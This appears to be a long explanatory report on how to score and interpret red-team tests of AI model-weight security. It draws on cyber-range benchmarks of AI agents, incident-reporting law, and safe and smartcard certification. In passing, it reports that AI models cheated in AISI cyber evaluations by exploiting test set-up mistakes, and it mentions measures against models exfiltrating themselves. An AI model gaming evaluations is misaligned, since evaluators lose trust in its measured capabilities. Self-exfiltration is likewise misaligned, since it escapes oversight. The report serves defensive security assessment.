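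*Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (Bianchi, Bassetti and Spognardi, 2023) proposes technique scores for human defenders too. The red team and the blue team each describe the attack in ATT&CK's terms, and software compares the two reports to produce four scores: whether the defenders understood the attack, whether they knew the right response, whether they carried it out, and how quickly they noticed the attack. The final score is an average of the four, which organisers can weight. With equal weights, a blue team that gets zero for carrying out the response and full marks for the rest scores 75 percent, even though it did nothing to stop the attacker. The proposal would save organisers a lot of manual grading, but Bianchi and colleagues had not yet finished a working platform and report no trial of it.

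In its account of the 2025 round, Forrester fairly objects that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE doesn't say which outcomes are better. Without an official judgment, vendors can also supply their own. An AI developer that publishes a long test record without a summary should likewise expect journalists and its own press office to each pick the number they prefer. It is better to agree before the test that the summary will state where the team started, the most serious flag it reached, and when the blue team detected it.

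### Playing for points

Red teams respond to the scoring rules as much as vendors do. National CyberWatch Center's guide tells students that the red team must vary its attacks to take the most points from them, because a second method on the same system scores again. A thief who already controls a server has no reason to break into it another way. The penalty for an outage also grows the longer it lasts, and a 2013 red-team blog quoted in the guide calls "keeping you down" an important strategy. Someone stealing customer records would probably prefer that the defenders notice nothing.

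At the invented developer, the insider who has reached F4 can break the tie by going back for F3. The encrypted file is worth 30 points, but it is useless to someone who can already read the weights, and getting it takes days that would be better spent trying to get a copy of the weights out. If the rules count F1 separately for every workstation, a team can earn as much from six workstations as from reading the weights, and a large developer has thousands of workstations. The designer should count each flag once and, if part of the red team's pay depends on success, tie the bonus to the primary objective rather than the total score. A second way into the cluster should still go in the report as a finding without points.

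Defenders can tune their systems to the score as well. If the blue team knows which 20 techniques the assessor will count, it can write an alarm for each and reach full coverage without getting any better at noticing an attacker who uses a different one. In Bianchi and colleagues' scheme, organisers can list the responses they want, and defenders score more for a listed response than for another suitable one in ATT&CK. This is useful for teaching standard practice, but it gives less credit to a defender who finds a good response that the organisers didn't think of.

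A developer can guard against this sort of tuning by copying MITRE's use of harmless activity. During the test, the control team can have ordinary staff do unusual but legitimate work, such as moving a large file between servers, and the assessor can count how often the blue team interferes. The red team should also be free to choose its techniques. Tuning a system to the flag "decrypted weights readable" is much harder than tuning it to a list of techniques, because the red team can reach the flag in many ways.

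### When points help

A contest needs a winner, so its scoring must combine different achievements into one total. Even arbitrary point values are fair if everyone knows the rules beforehand and defends the same network. Points are also good feedback for trainees. Andreolini and colleagues want instructors to follow each student over several exercises to see who is improving, stuck or getting worse.

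The same applies to an organisation that repeats a test under fixed rules. Suppose the invented developer runs the twelve-week test from a workstation every year, with the same flags and values. The red team reaches F2 and F4 in the first year, only F2 in the second, and F2 and F3 in the third. The scores are 80, 20 and 50, so a board can see at a glance that security improved a great deal after the first year and then slipped. The ranking doesn't depend on exact values either, because it requires only that F4 be worth more than F3, which few people would dispute.

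Besides the points, the starting foothold, the length of the test, the conditions for leg-ups and the size of the surrogate must stay the same, or the assessor can't tell whether a lower score reflects better defences or a harder test. The red team's skill is the hardest to keep constant. Hiring the same company helps, although its staff may change, and a returning team already knows the network. MITRE Engenuity's evaluations are repeatable, as it says, so a vendor can measure gradual improvement by running the same emulation again. However, each new public round imitates different attackers, and participation fell from 19 vendors in 2024 to 11 in 2025, with Microsoft among those missing. Comparing the average results from those two years would therefore give very little evidence of whether products had improved.

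A developer that later changes its flags or their point values can rescore old tests only if it has kept a full record of which flags were reached, which were granted and which were never tried. Nobody can reconstruct that record from a total score such as 60.

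## Estimating the chance of theft from incomplete attacks

A developer may commission several red-team tests without any team getting a readable copy of the weights out. Some teams may still have come close, and the developer will want to know how often attacks like these would succeed. An assessor who knows how far each team got can estimate the chance of passing each stage and combine the estimates.

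### Multiplying the stages

Suppose that 80 percent of attackers who target the invented developer gain a foothold on a workstation (F1). Half of those get into the research cluster (F2), a quarter of those read the decrypted weights (F4), and a fifth of those get a readable copy out (F6). Each figure is a conditional success rate, the share of attempts that reach the next stage among those that reached the stage before it. The chance that an attempt ends in theft is the product:

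0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02

Out of 50 attackers, on average, 40 gain a foothold, 20 enter the cluster, 5 read the weights and 1 steals them. A developer that tests the whole chain would therefore see a theft about once in 50 runs. Even after 50 runs, there is a 36 percent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that it has seen none. It would need 149 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and few developers would pay for that many.

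Testing the stages separately takes much less work for the same precision. If all four stages take about the same time, 20 attempts at the whole chain take as long as 20 attempts at each stage, with a foothold granted at the start of each. Only one team in ten reaches the last stage in whole-chain tests, so 20 tests provide about two tries at it, and there is a two-in-three chance that none of the 20 ends in theft. The typical error (standard deviation) of the estimate is 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 2 percent risk being estimated. With 20 tries at each stage, the error falls to about 1.4 points, which is still large relative to the risk. Nearly half of the remaining uncertainty comes from the last stage, so any extra tests would be most useful there.

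The chance of theft also depends on where the attacker starts. For someone who already has a workstation, it is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2.5 percent. For an engineer who starts in the research cluster, it is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 percent, if the later rates are the same for an insider.

These chances are all per attempt. If ten attackers try independently, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent. A developer that reports a 2 percent risk should say whether the figure is per attempt or per year.

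### When one stage affects the next

Multiplying the success rates of the stages always gives the correct chance of theft if the assessor measures each rate among attackers who got through the earlier stages by themselves. The rate for a stage can be very different when the assessor gives attackers a foothold to start from.

Suppose that a fault in the developer's login system comes and goes with software updates, so that half of all attacks take place while it is present. Two stages depend on the login system. With the fault, an attacker has a 0.9 chance of passing each of them, and without it, a 0.1 chance. An assessor who doesn't know about the fault and tests the stages separately finds that each has an average success rate of 0.5, and multiplies them to get 0.25. But the true rate is:

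0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

The product is too low because nine in ten attackers who pass the first of the two stages arrived while the fault was present. The chance of passing the second stage after passing the first is therefore 0.82 instead of 0.5, and the chance of passing both is 0.5 × 0.82, or 0.41. The error grows as the chain gets longer. If four stages depend on the fault, the product is about 6 percent and the true rate is about 33 percent.

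A shared cause can be non-technical, such as an exceptionally skilled red team, which will do better than average at every stage, or an understaffed blue team, which will miss things at every stage. If the assessor can identify the cause, they can calculate the product separately with and without it (0.81 and 0.01 in this example) and average the results. If the cause is unknown, the assessor can look for it in the record, for instance by checking whether the same password or neglected system helped the red team at several stages.

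This problem is why RAND's requirement for independent layers is so demanding. If each of the four layers at SL4 stops nine attackers in ten and the layers are independent, one attacker in 10,000 gets through. But if one attacker in 20 takes over an administrator's account that opens all four layers, at least one in 20 gets through, which is 500 times as many. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal this unless the testers also looked for what the layers have in common.

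The product can also be too high. An attacker who breaks in noisily may alert the defenders and make the next stage harder than it would be from a granted foothold. Suppose half of attackers get in, and half of the teams that start from a quiet foothold pass the next stage. The product is 25 percent, but if only a fifth of those who broke in themselves pass that stage, the true rate is 10 percent. In CISA's test of the water utility, for example, the team's later progress started from a granted machine where nothing suspicious had happened yet.

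Finally, multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one route leaves out the other routes. Suppose an attacker has a 15 percent chance of reading the weights from the stored file and an independent 20 percent chance of reading them from a server's memory. An attacker who tries both has a 32 percent chance of success (1 − 0.85 × 0.8), but an assessor whose chain includes only the stored file would report 15 percent.

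### Attempts that ran out of time

The twelve-week test ended only two weeks after the red team could first read the weights. Statisticians call such an unfinished attempt censored, because the assessor knows that the team had not stolen a copy when the test ended, but not whether it would have succeeded later.

Suppose ten teams have reached F4 and try to send the surrogate out. Two succeed, the blue team removes three, and five are still working when their tests end. The success rate is 20 percent (2 in 10) if the assessor counts those five as failures, and 40 percent (2 in 5) if the assessor leaves them out. With unlimited time, none or all of the five might have succeeded, so the results alone show only that the rate for these teams lies between 20 and 70 percent.

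The assessor can do better by using the time each team spent at the stage. Suppose the ten teams spent 40 weeks there in total. That is one success per 20 weeks and one removal per 13. If these rates stay constant, the chance that a team succeeds within *w* weeks is:

(2/5) × (1 − e^(−5*w*/40))

The fraction 2/5 is the share of decided attempts that succeeded, and the rest of the formula is the chance that an attempt is decided by week *w*. The result is 31 percent for an attacker with twelve weeks to spend on this stage and about 40 percent for one with a year. Under this method, the team from the twelve-week test contributes two weeks in which it neither succeeded nor got caught, which is very little evidence either way.

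The assumption of constant rates often fails, especially for the invented developer's capped link. The transfer takes two years, so a team using the link cannot finish in week three or week thirty, whatever the formula gives. The assessor therefore needs to know how each team was spending its time. If the team was looking for a way around the cap, a weekly rate makes sense. If it was waiting for a transfer, the assessor should calculate how long the transfer would take and consider whether the blue team would notice in that time.

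The method also assumes that when a test ends doesn't depend on how likely the red team was to succeed. If the control team stops tests that seem unlikely to succeed, the unfinished attempts are the weaker ones, and the formula overstates the risk. The formula understates the risk if the control team stops a test because the red team is getting too close to the real weights. The recorded reason for each ending shows whether either happened.

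### What a handful of runs can prove

The more tests a developer has run without losing its surrogate, the more strongly it can claim that theft is unlikely. If the true success rate of attacks is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent, and at any higher rate the chance would be even smaller.

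| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 149 | 2% |

For larger numbers of runs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number. A developer that commissions one test a year could claim a rate below 45 percent only after five years in which its defences stayed the same and attackers did not improve.

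These bounds also assume that the runs are independent and complete. Five runs by the same team in the same month may all meet the same alert blue team, so they provide less evidence than five independent runs. Runs that ended for lack of time also provide less evidence than complete ones.

The bound is especially useful when nobody has passed a stage. If five teams try to send the surrogate out and all fail, the estimated rate for that stage is zero, and so is the product for the whole chain, no matter how easily the teams passed the earlier stages. Using the upper bound is more honest. If a tenth of attackers get as far as reading the weights, and up to 45 percent of those could get them out, the risk of theft could be as high as 4.5 percent. This treats the tenth as exact, and if it is also an estimate from a few tests, the true upper bound is higher.

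In the invented developer's only test from a workstation, the red team reached F2 and F4. One success in one run rules out only success rates below 5 percent. The developer learns more from how the team succeeded. If the team used a weakness that is still there and that any competent attacker would find, the developer has good reason to expect the next attacker to succeed too, but that expectation is a judgment about the weakness, not a calculation from one run.

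### How milestone estimates did in 2024

Researchers who test AI agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) have been able to compare estimates from partial progress with actual completion rates, because they can reset the network and repeat the attack from the same starting point. Human red teams can't do this, because they learn from each attempt and the client pays for all of them.

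*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes two ways to estimate an agent's chance of completing a task when it succeeds too rarely for testers to measure the rate by counting successes. In the milestone method, testers divide the task into parts, measure how often the agent completes each part when the earlier ones are done, and multiply these rates. In expert best-of-N, the agent proposes several next actions, a human expert picks the best, and testers lower the estimate to account for the expert's help.

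*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) tested both methods on tasks with known completion rates. Both gave steadier estimates than counting successes, but both were biased. The milestone method underestimated the true rate on many realistic tasks because it relied on overly strong assumptions about how an agent reaches the end. Expert best-of-N underestimated it on every task, and by more. Højmark and colleagues attributed this to the discount. If testers treat each choice between two proposals as a one-in-two chance, for example, ten choices reduce the estimate by a factor of 1,024, even if either proposal would usually have worked.

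The agents of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so their completion rates are only of historical interest, but the biases are still relevant to a red-team test. A chain that omits a possible route leads to the same kind of underestimate as the milestone method. The failure of expert best-of-N is a warning against assigning a numerical value to outside help, such as counting a flag reached with the control team's advice as half a flag.

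### A 32-step attack, repeated ten times

The most useful recent data come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network.

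AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attacks, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Could someone who knew only the average of 22 steps have predicted the three complete attacks? The simplest assumption is that every step is equally hard and that a run ends at the first step the model fails. If the chance of passing a step is *q*, the average number of steps completed is:

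*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … + *q*³²

The expected number of steps passed before the first failure equals 22 when *q*, the chance of passing each step, is about 0.976. The chance of passing all 32 steps is then 0.976^32, or about 46 percent. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs (30 percent), but a model with a true completion rate of 46 percent would finish three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for three out of ten is 7 to 65 percent. It would take about 70 runs to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 46 percent from one of 30 percent.

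The same calculation is possible for other models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, compares Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the most capable American models in July. The last row of the table assumes that the two American models with the most completed runs are the ones that averaged 28.5 steps.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Completion rate if all steps were equally hard | Runs completed |
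|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Every row shows fewer finished runs than the assumption of equal difficulty predicts, though no single row disproves it. Together, the models finished 17 of 50 runs, while the assumption predicts about 25, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Some of the later steps are probably harder than the rest, so a run can pass many easy steps and then get stuck. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs averaged almost 18 steps, compared with the 13 or 14 expected if all steps were equally hard.

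The average alone allows an even wider range of results. Ten runs average 22 steps if all of them stop at step 22 without completing the attack. They also average 22 if six runs finish and the other four complete seven steps each. An assessor should therefore report where each run stopped, because several runs stopping at the same step points to a specific obstacle that the average doesn't show.

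Even then, the cause may be unclear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. According to AISI, the number of steps doesn't show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long attack going. Similarly, only the detailed record can show whether a defence stopped a human team or the team lost track of what it was doing.

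AISI also limited each run to 100 million tokens, and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit and would probably do better with more. The limit probably cut off at least some of the seven unfinished runs, so 3 in 10 is the completion rate within that limit, not the rate for an attacker willing to use more tokens.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. A gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time between two equally good models. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 runs on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished that range before.

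Ten runs may be too few, but long runs are expensive to repeat. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. The same principle applies to a series of stage tests with human teams.

Testers also have to check that the agent completed a run without cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent reaches the end by exploiting a mistake in the test set-up, a scorer who checks only the final flag will count the run as a success, even though it gives little evidence of what the agent could do on a real network.

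### What changes when someone defends the network

The absence of defenders affects every factor in the product, because a real intruder has to pass each step without being removed. Suppose an attacker never fails at any of the 32 steps, but at each one there is a separate chance that defenders notice and remove it. The attacker finishes 72 percent of the time if that chance is 1 percent, but only 3 percent of the time if it is 10 percent. Completion rates from an undefended range are therefore nearly useless for predicting theft from a well-defended company unless the assessor also knows how good the defenders are.

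AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps. The range represents a company that does sensitive research, and attackers have to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI did not plant a route for them to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, as well as a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation.

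Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI left out a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run that was cut short by a technical problem. It was right to do so, because the problem had nothing to do with how well the attack was going. Leaving the run out raises the 95 percent lower bound on GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 66 percent (11 of 12) to 76 percent (11 of 11).

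A configuration error let the models reach internal systems directly, although they still had no login credentials. AISI treats this as assumed compromise. It plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which would provide the missing estimate of the chance of getting in.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points are fair, and they affect different parts of the estimate. The technical barriers in Zero Energy may be at least as strong as those in real networks, but the chance that the attacker would be removed was close to zero.

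Some other tests do include defences. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some have software that protects individual machines, and some have honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks that start from a foothold, and 46.3 percent when given specific hints. Systems often gave different results when they repeated a task. They also set off honeypots and left signs that could alert defenders.

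Liu and colleagues also tested how well the systems could find and exploit flaws in web applications, which is a common way to gain a foothold. The best system found and exploited 16.1 percent of the flaws. Multiplying this by 31.7 percent gives about 5 percent, but that does not estimate the chance that an attack would succeed from start to finish, because neither number is a conditional success rate for a stage. An attacker needs only one way in, and the 15 applications had about seven flaws each. If any flaw were enough and the system had an independent 16.1 percent chance of finding and exploiting each one, it would get into about 70 percent of the applications. The 31.7 percent is a share of tasks, and Liu and colleagues describe even the best system as far from taking over a whole network. An assessor has to check what each published rate measures before multiplying them.

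High scores on separate skills can be misleading. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in every exercise on attacking networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, and in 52 percent of those on evading detection. Multiplying these three scores gives 52 percent, yet the model did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. Similarly, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that models scored about 70 percent on questions about security but only 20 to 40 percent in contests where they had to attack and defend at the same time.

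AI results also go out of date quickly. A developer that estimated the chance of an AI-driven break-in from GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Zero Energy would have used a success rate of zero, but the two newer models never failed. If an assessor multiplies a rate from April by one from December, the resulting estimate may not match any real attacker.

None of these results gives the chance that an attacker steals model weights. The attack on Zero Energy ends with control of the research systems, which at the invented developer would be somewhere beyond F2, and the range doesn't require the attacker to move a large file past a capped link. An assessor could use the result as evidence that a capable AI model will get from a position inside the network to the research cluster if nobody intervenes. To estimate the success rates for reading the decrypted weights and getting a copy out, the assessor would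 have to test the developer's own key service, servers and link with the developer's blue team on duty.

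## What existing rules count as a failure

By the end of the twelve-week test at the invented developer, the red team could read the weights but had not copied them outside the company. A designer deciding whether that counts as a failure can look at the criteria used in AI law and in older fields that protect cash, secret keys and nuclear material.

Most of the AI rules define a reportable incident, a real event that a developer has to tell a government about, whereas a failure criterion applies to a test. An incident rule can require that harm has occurred, because its purpose is to inform officials about events that matter, but a test has to end before any harm. The red team also has permission to be there, so its access isn't unauthorised and normally gives the developer nothing to report.

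### Incidents that developers must report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, requires them to report "critical safety incidents". One kind is unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a model's weights, but the codified text on the legal site Counsel Stack adds the condition "that results in death or bodily injury". The condition most naturally applies to all three acts. On that reading, a developer would not have to report the theft of a complete, readable copy of the weights under this clause unless the theft resulted in death or injury.

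According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or less if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury. The deadline helps little when a theft goes unnoticed. Suppose a thief copies the weights in March and uses them in September to plan an attack that injures people. The developer has to hear of the attack and trace it to its model before it knows it has an incident to report.

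New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally set its reporting threshold much earlier in the attack chain. According to National Law Review, the version first signed gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them could qualify without anyone being hurt, if it gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm". Lawmakers then amended the Act, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the same condition of death or bodily injury as in California. The amended Act borrows other Californian language too, so lawmakers probably wanted to give developers one definition in both states. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a report must explain why the incident qualifies, so a report of stolen weights would have to cite a death or injury.

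Two bills in the US Congress drop the condition that harm must result. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), unauthorised access to the weights is a critical safety incident, whatever follows. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, says three of its four triggers require no harm.

The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) also covers attempted theft, if the developer "reasonably assesses" that the attempt had "a credible prospect" of obtaining the weights. PYMNTS reports that developers would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department, and that the sponsor described the bill as an early-warning mechanism.

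That bill comes closest to scoring an incomplete attack, because someone has to judge how likely an interrupted thief was to finish. Under the conditional success rates used earlier for the invented developer, an intruder whom defenders remove from the research cluster had a 5 percent chance of getting a readable copy out. The bill sets no numerical threshold for "credible" and leaves the assessment to the developer, which has an obvious incentive to conclude that its intruders had little chance of succeeding.

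The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code treats exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear whether the breach would be serious if an intruder read the weights but took nothing. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

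The table applies these rules to a real intruder at the invented developer.

| Rule | Intruder reads the weights but removes nothing | Readable copy leaves, no known injury | Copy leaves and someone is injured as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it shows critical harm or increased risk of it |
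| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| EU Code | Reportable if the breach is serious | Reportable | Reportable |

The Californian definition would be useless as a failure criterion because it requires an injury. Red teams don't injure anyone with the weights they reach, so every developer would pass every test. The FRONTIER Act's definition is easier to adapt. If a designer replaces "unauthorised access" with "access by the red team", the developer fails the twelve-week test in week ten, at F4. The designer would still have to decide whether an account that can open the encrypted file (F3) counts as access to the weights.

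### Security goals without a pass mark

Some AI rules do concern protection itself. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes a separate duty in the Californian law, under which developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This duty applies even if nobody is injured, and the word "transfer" suggests that a failure occurs when a copy of the weights moves. But the duty only requires developers to describe their practices, which they can do accurately without anyone testing whether those practices work.

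The EU Code goes further and requires each developer that signs it to set a security goal. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the goal must specify which attackers the defences should protect against, including insiders. The measures against insiders include background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to exfiltrate itself. The Code also requires security assurance, including red-team testing, but it doesn't specify the stage at which a simulated attacker counts as having succeeded.

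The companies' own frameworks have had the same gap. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights of its more capable models, and listed independent testing by expert red teams as one way to check. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels aligned with RAND's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied security controls to models with high capability in dangerous fields. All three described the protection a model should have, but none named a flag whose capture would show that the protection was missing. Companies revise these documents, sometimes heavily, so a test plan that relies on one should name the version.

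As of late 2026, no government or independent body was known to have set a pass criterion for red-team tests of weight security. The closest is RAND's rule that the failure of one independent layer counts as a failure of the system, but it isn't a criterion for a whole attack. A developer that announces it has passed such a test is therefore relying on a standard that it or its testers chose.

### How large a hole defeats a safe

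Safes have long had pass criteria. UL, an American testing organisation, certifies them under UL 687, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), which is still listed as active. *AmVault TL-15 and TL-30* (2022), from the manufacturer AmSec, summarises the two best-known classes. A TL-15 safe must resist entry for 15 minutes of net working time against common hand tools, drills and similar equipment. A TL-30 safe must resist for 30 minutes, and the testers may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels.

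According to AmSec, testers count as having broken in once they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole right through the door or front of the safe. They don't have to take anything out. The dealer Safe and Vault Store says the size was chosen because a burglar needs an opening large enough to withdraw valuables. Once the hole exists, the safe can no longer stop the theft, so showing that someone can pull banknotes through it would add very little.

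Net working time is the time during which a tool is on the safe. According to Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*, the clock stops when the tool comes off, so testers can rest, change a drill bit or discuss the next step without using up their 15 minutes. The test may therefore take much longer than the rating suggests. A 2000 guide by the US Naval Facilities Engineering Service Center instead describes the ratings in "man-minutes". Two people working at the same time for 15 minutes use 15 minutes of working time but 30 man-minutes. The plan for a weight-protection test can cause the same confusion if it gives "twelve weeks" without stating whether that means calendar time or the testers' working time.

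The size of the hole also needs careful wording. Safe and Vault Store's page describes it as "a 6" square opening", which would be 36 square inches, while AmSec's summary gives 6 square inches. A safe with the same damage could fail under one wording and pass under the other.

A time limit plays a different part in a safe rating than in most red-team exercises. A TL-15 safe passes if it holds for 15 minutes, because its maker claims only that much and the owner relies on alarms and guards to stop a longer attack. At the invented developer, the result after twelve weeks was censored, because the client's budget had set the limit and nobody had claimed that the weights would be safe for only that long. If a developer did make such a claim, for example that its blue team will remove any intruder within three weeks, its tests would have a natural end.

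### Two sizes of opening, and strongrooms

The European standard EN 1143-1, which Standards Malaysia adopts in *Secure storage units* (2014), requires a safe to meet one minimum for partial access and another for complete access. Testers check for both by pushing rigid blocks through the hole. The block can be a cylinder 125 millimetres across for partial access (about 125 square centimetres in area) and 350 millimetres across for complete access (nearly 1,000 square centimetres). Opening the door wide enough also counts as complete access. UL's six square inches are only about 39 square centimetres, so a hole that fails an American safe may be too small to count as partial access in Europe.

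The result is a number of resistance units, calculated from the time the attack takes and the tools it needs:

resistance = minutes of tool use × tool coefficient + basic value

The coefficient is higher for tools more likely to give the burglar away through noise, smoke or fumes. The basic value reflects how hard the tool is to obtain, transport and use. If a tool with a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 10 makes the hole in 8 minutes, the resistance is 50 units. Each minute of work with a quiet tool adds fewer units, so a safe has to withstand it for longer to get the same grade.

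| Grade of safe | Units required for partial access | Units required for complete access |
|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 50 |
| II | 50 | 80 |
| III | 80 | 120 |
| VI | 270 | 400 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 |

A safe must meet the minimums for both partial and complete access. If it resists complete access for 500 units but partial access for only 45, it gets no better than grade I, whereas averaging the two scores would have hidden the weakness.

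Strongrooms have a minimum for complete access only, probably because a burglar reaching through a small hole can't get at much of what is inside. The standard defines a strongroom as more than a metre long inside in every direction. The same hole would defeat a smaller container, where the contents are within reach.

Committees also change what counts as a failure. Safes can earn an extra designation for resisting explosives. Testers set off a charge and then continue the attack with tools. Until 2012 they had to gain complete access after the explosion, but since then partial access has been enough. A small hole takes less work than a large one, so it became harder for a safe to achieve a given number of units.

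The standard lets testers abandon an attack when they can't expect to learn anything more that affects the grade, for instance because the attack has already taken more units than an earlier successful one. The abandoned attack still counts as one of the required tests. This is reasonable because the grade depends on the easiest way in, and an attack that has already taken more units can't change it. The same reason would justify ending a red team's attempt on one route to the weights if another team had already reached them faster, but not stopping the first attempt because it looked unpromising.

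UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes three levels of testing for residential containers such as gun safes. At the second level, two technicians have ten minutes to make an opening of six square inches. At the third, they have the same time but better tools, and the container fails if they make an opening of two square inches. A designer can therefore make a test more demanding by counting less progress as a failure, as well as by strengthening the attacker.

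### When nobody notices the entry

Burglary-rated safes are for cash, drugs and jewels, and the Navy guide rules them out for classified documents. A Class 5 door for a vault that holds such documents must resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours. Covert entry leaves traces that an expert would find but an ordinary user would miss, while surreptitious entry leaves no trace that an expert inspection would find.

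A vault door must resist surreptitious entry for 120 times as long as forced entry. Entry counts as the failure in all three categories, but the time the door has to hold depends on how much the owner would learn afterwards. An owner will notice that cash is gone, but a spy can photograph a document and leave it in the vault. If the door has been broken open, the owner knows that the secrets are out and can change codes or plans, but after an entry without traces the owner keeps relying on them.

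A thief can steal weights or documents by copying them, without removing the original. Discovering the theft is less useful with weights, because the developer can't change the stolen model.

### Part of a key from a smartcard

Bank cards and electronic passports contain chips that hold secret keys. Laboratories test many of these chips under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. An attacker can hold the chip with no guard or blue team nearby, so evaluators assume that a determined attacker can try almost anything. They ask how much effort the attack takes.

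European certification bodies publish *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, which laboratories use to score attacks on chips. The laboratory gives points for the time an attack needs, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the chip's design, the number of chips used up, and the equipment. It scores the effort of working out the attack for the first time separately from repeating it on another card, then adds the two scores. Repetition matters because millions of people may carry the same chip. In widely used editions, a chip that claims resistance to the strongest class of attacker fails if any working attack scores below 31 points.

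A successful attack therefore doesn't always mean that the chip fails. The chip fails if the laboratory extracts a key by a method that scores 29, but it can pass if the only method that works scores 33, because the attackers it is claimed to resist couldn't carry out that attack. Evaluators call the remaining weakness a residual vulnerability.

The guidance also covers attacks that the laboratory doesn't finish. If an experiment reveals only some bits of a key, the evaluator has to consider how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by further measurements or by trying every possibility. The laboratory doesn't have to carry out the whole attack if it has clearly gained access to something the chip protects and the complete attack would be realistic.

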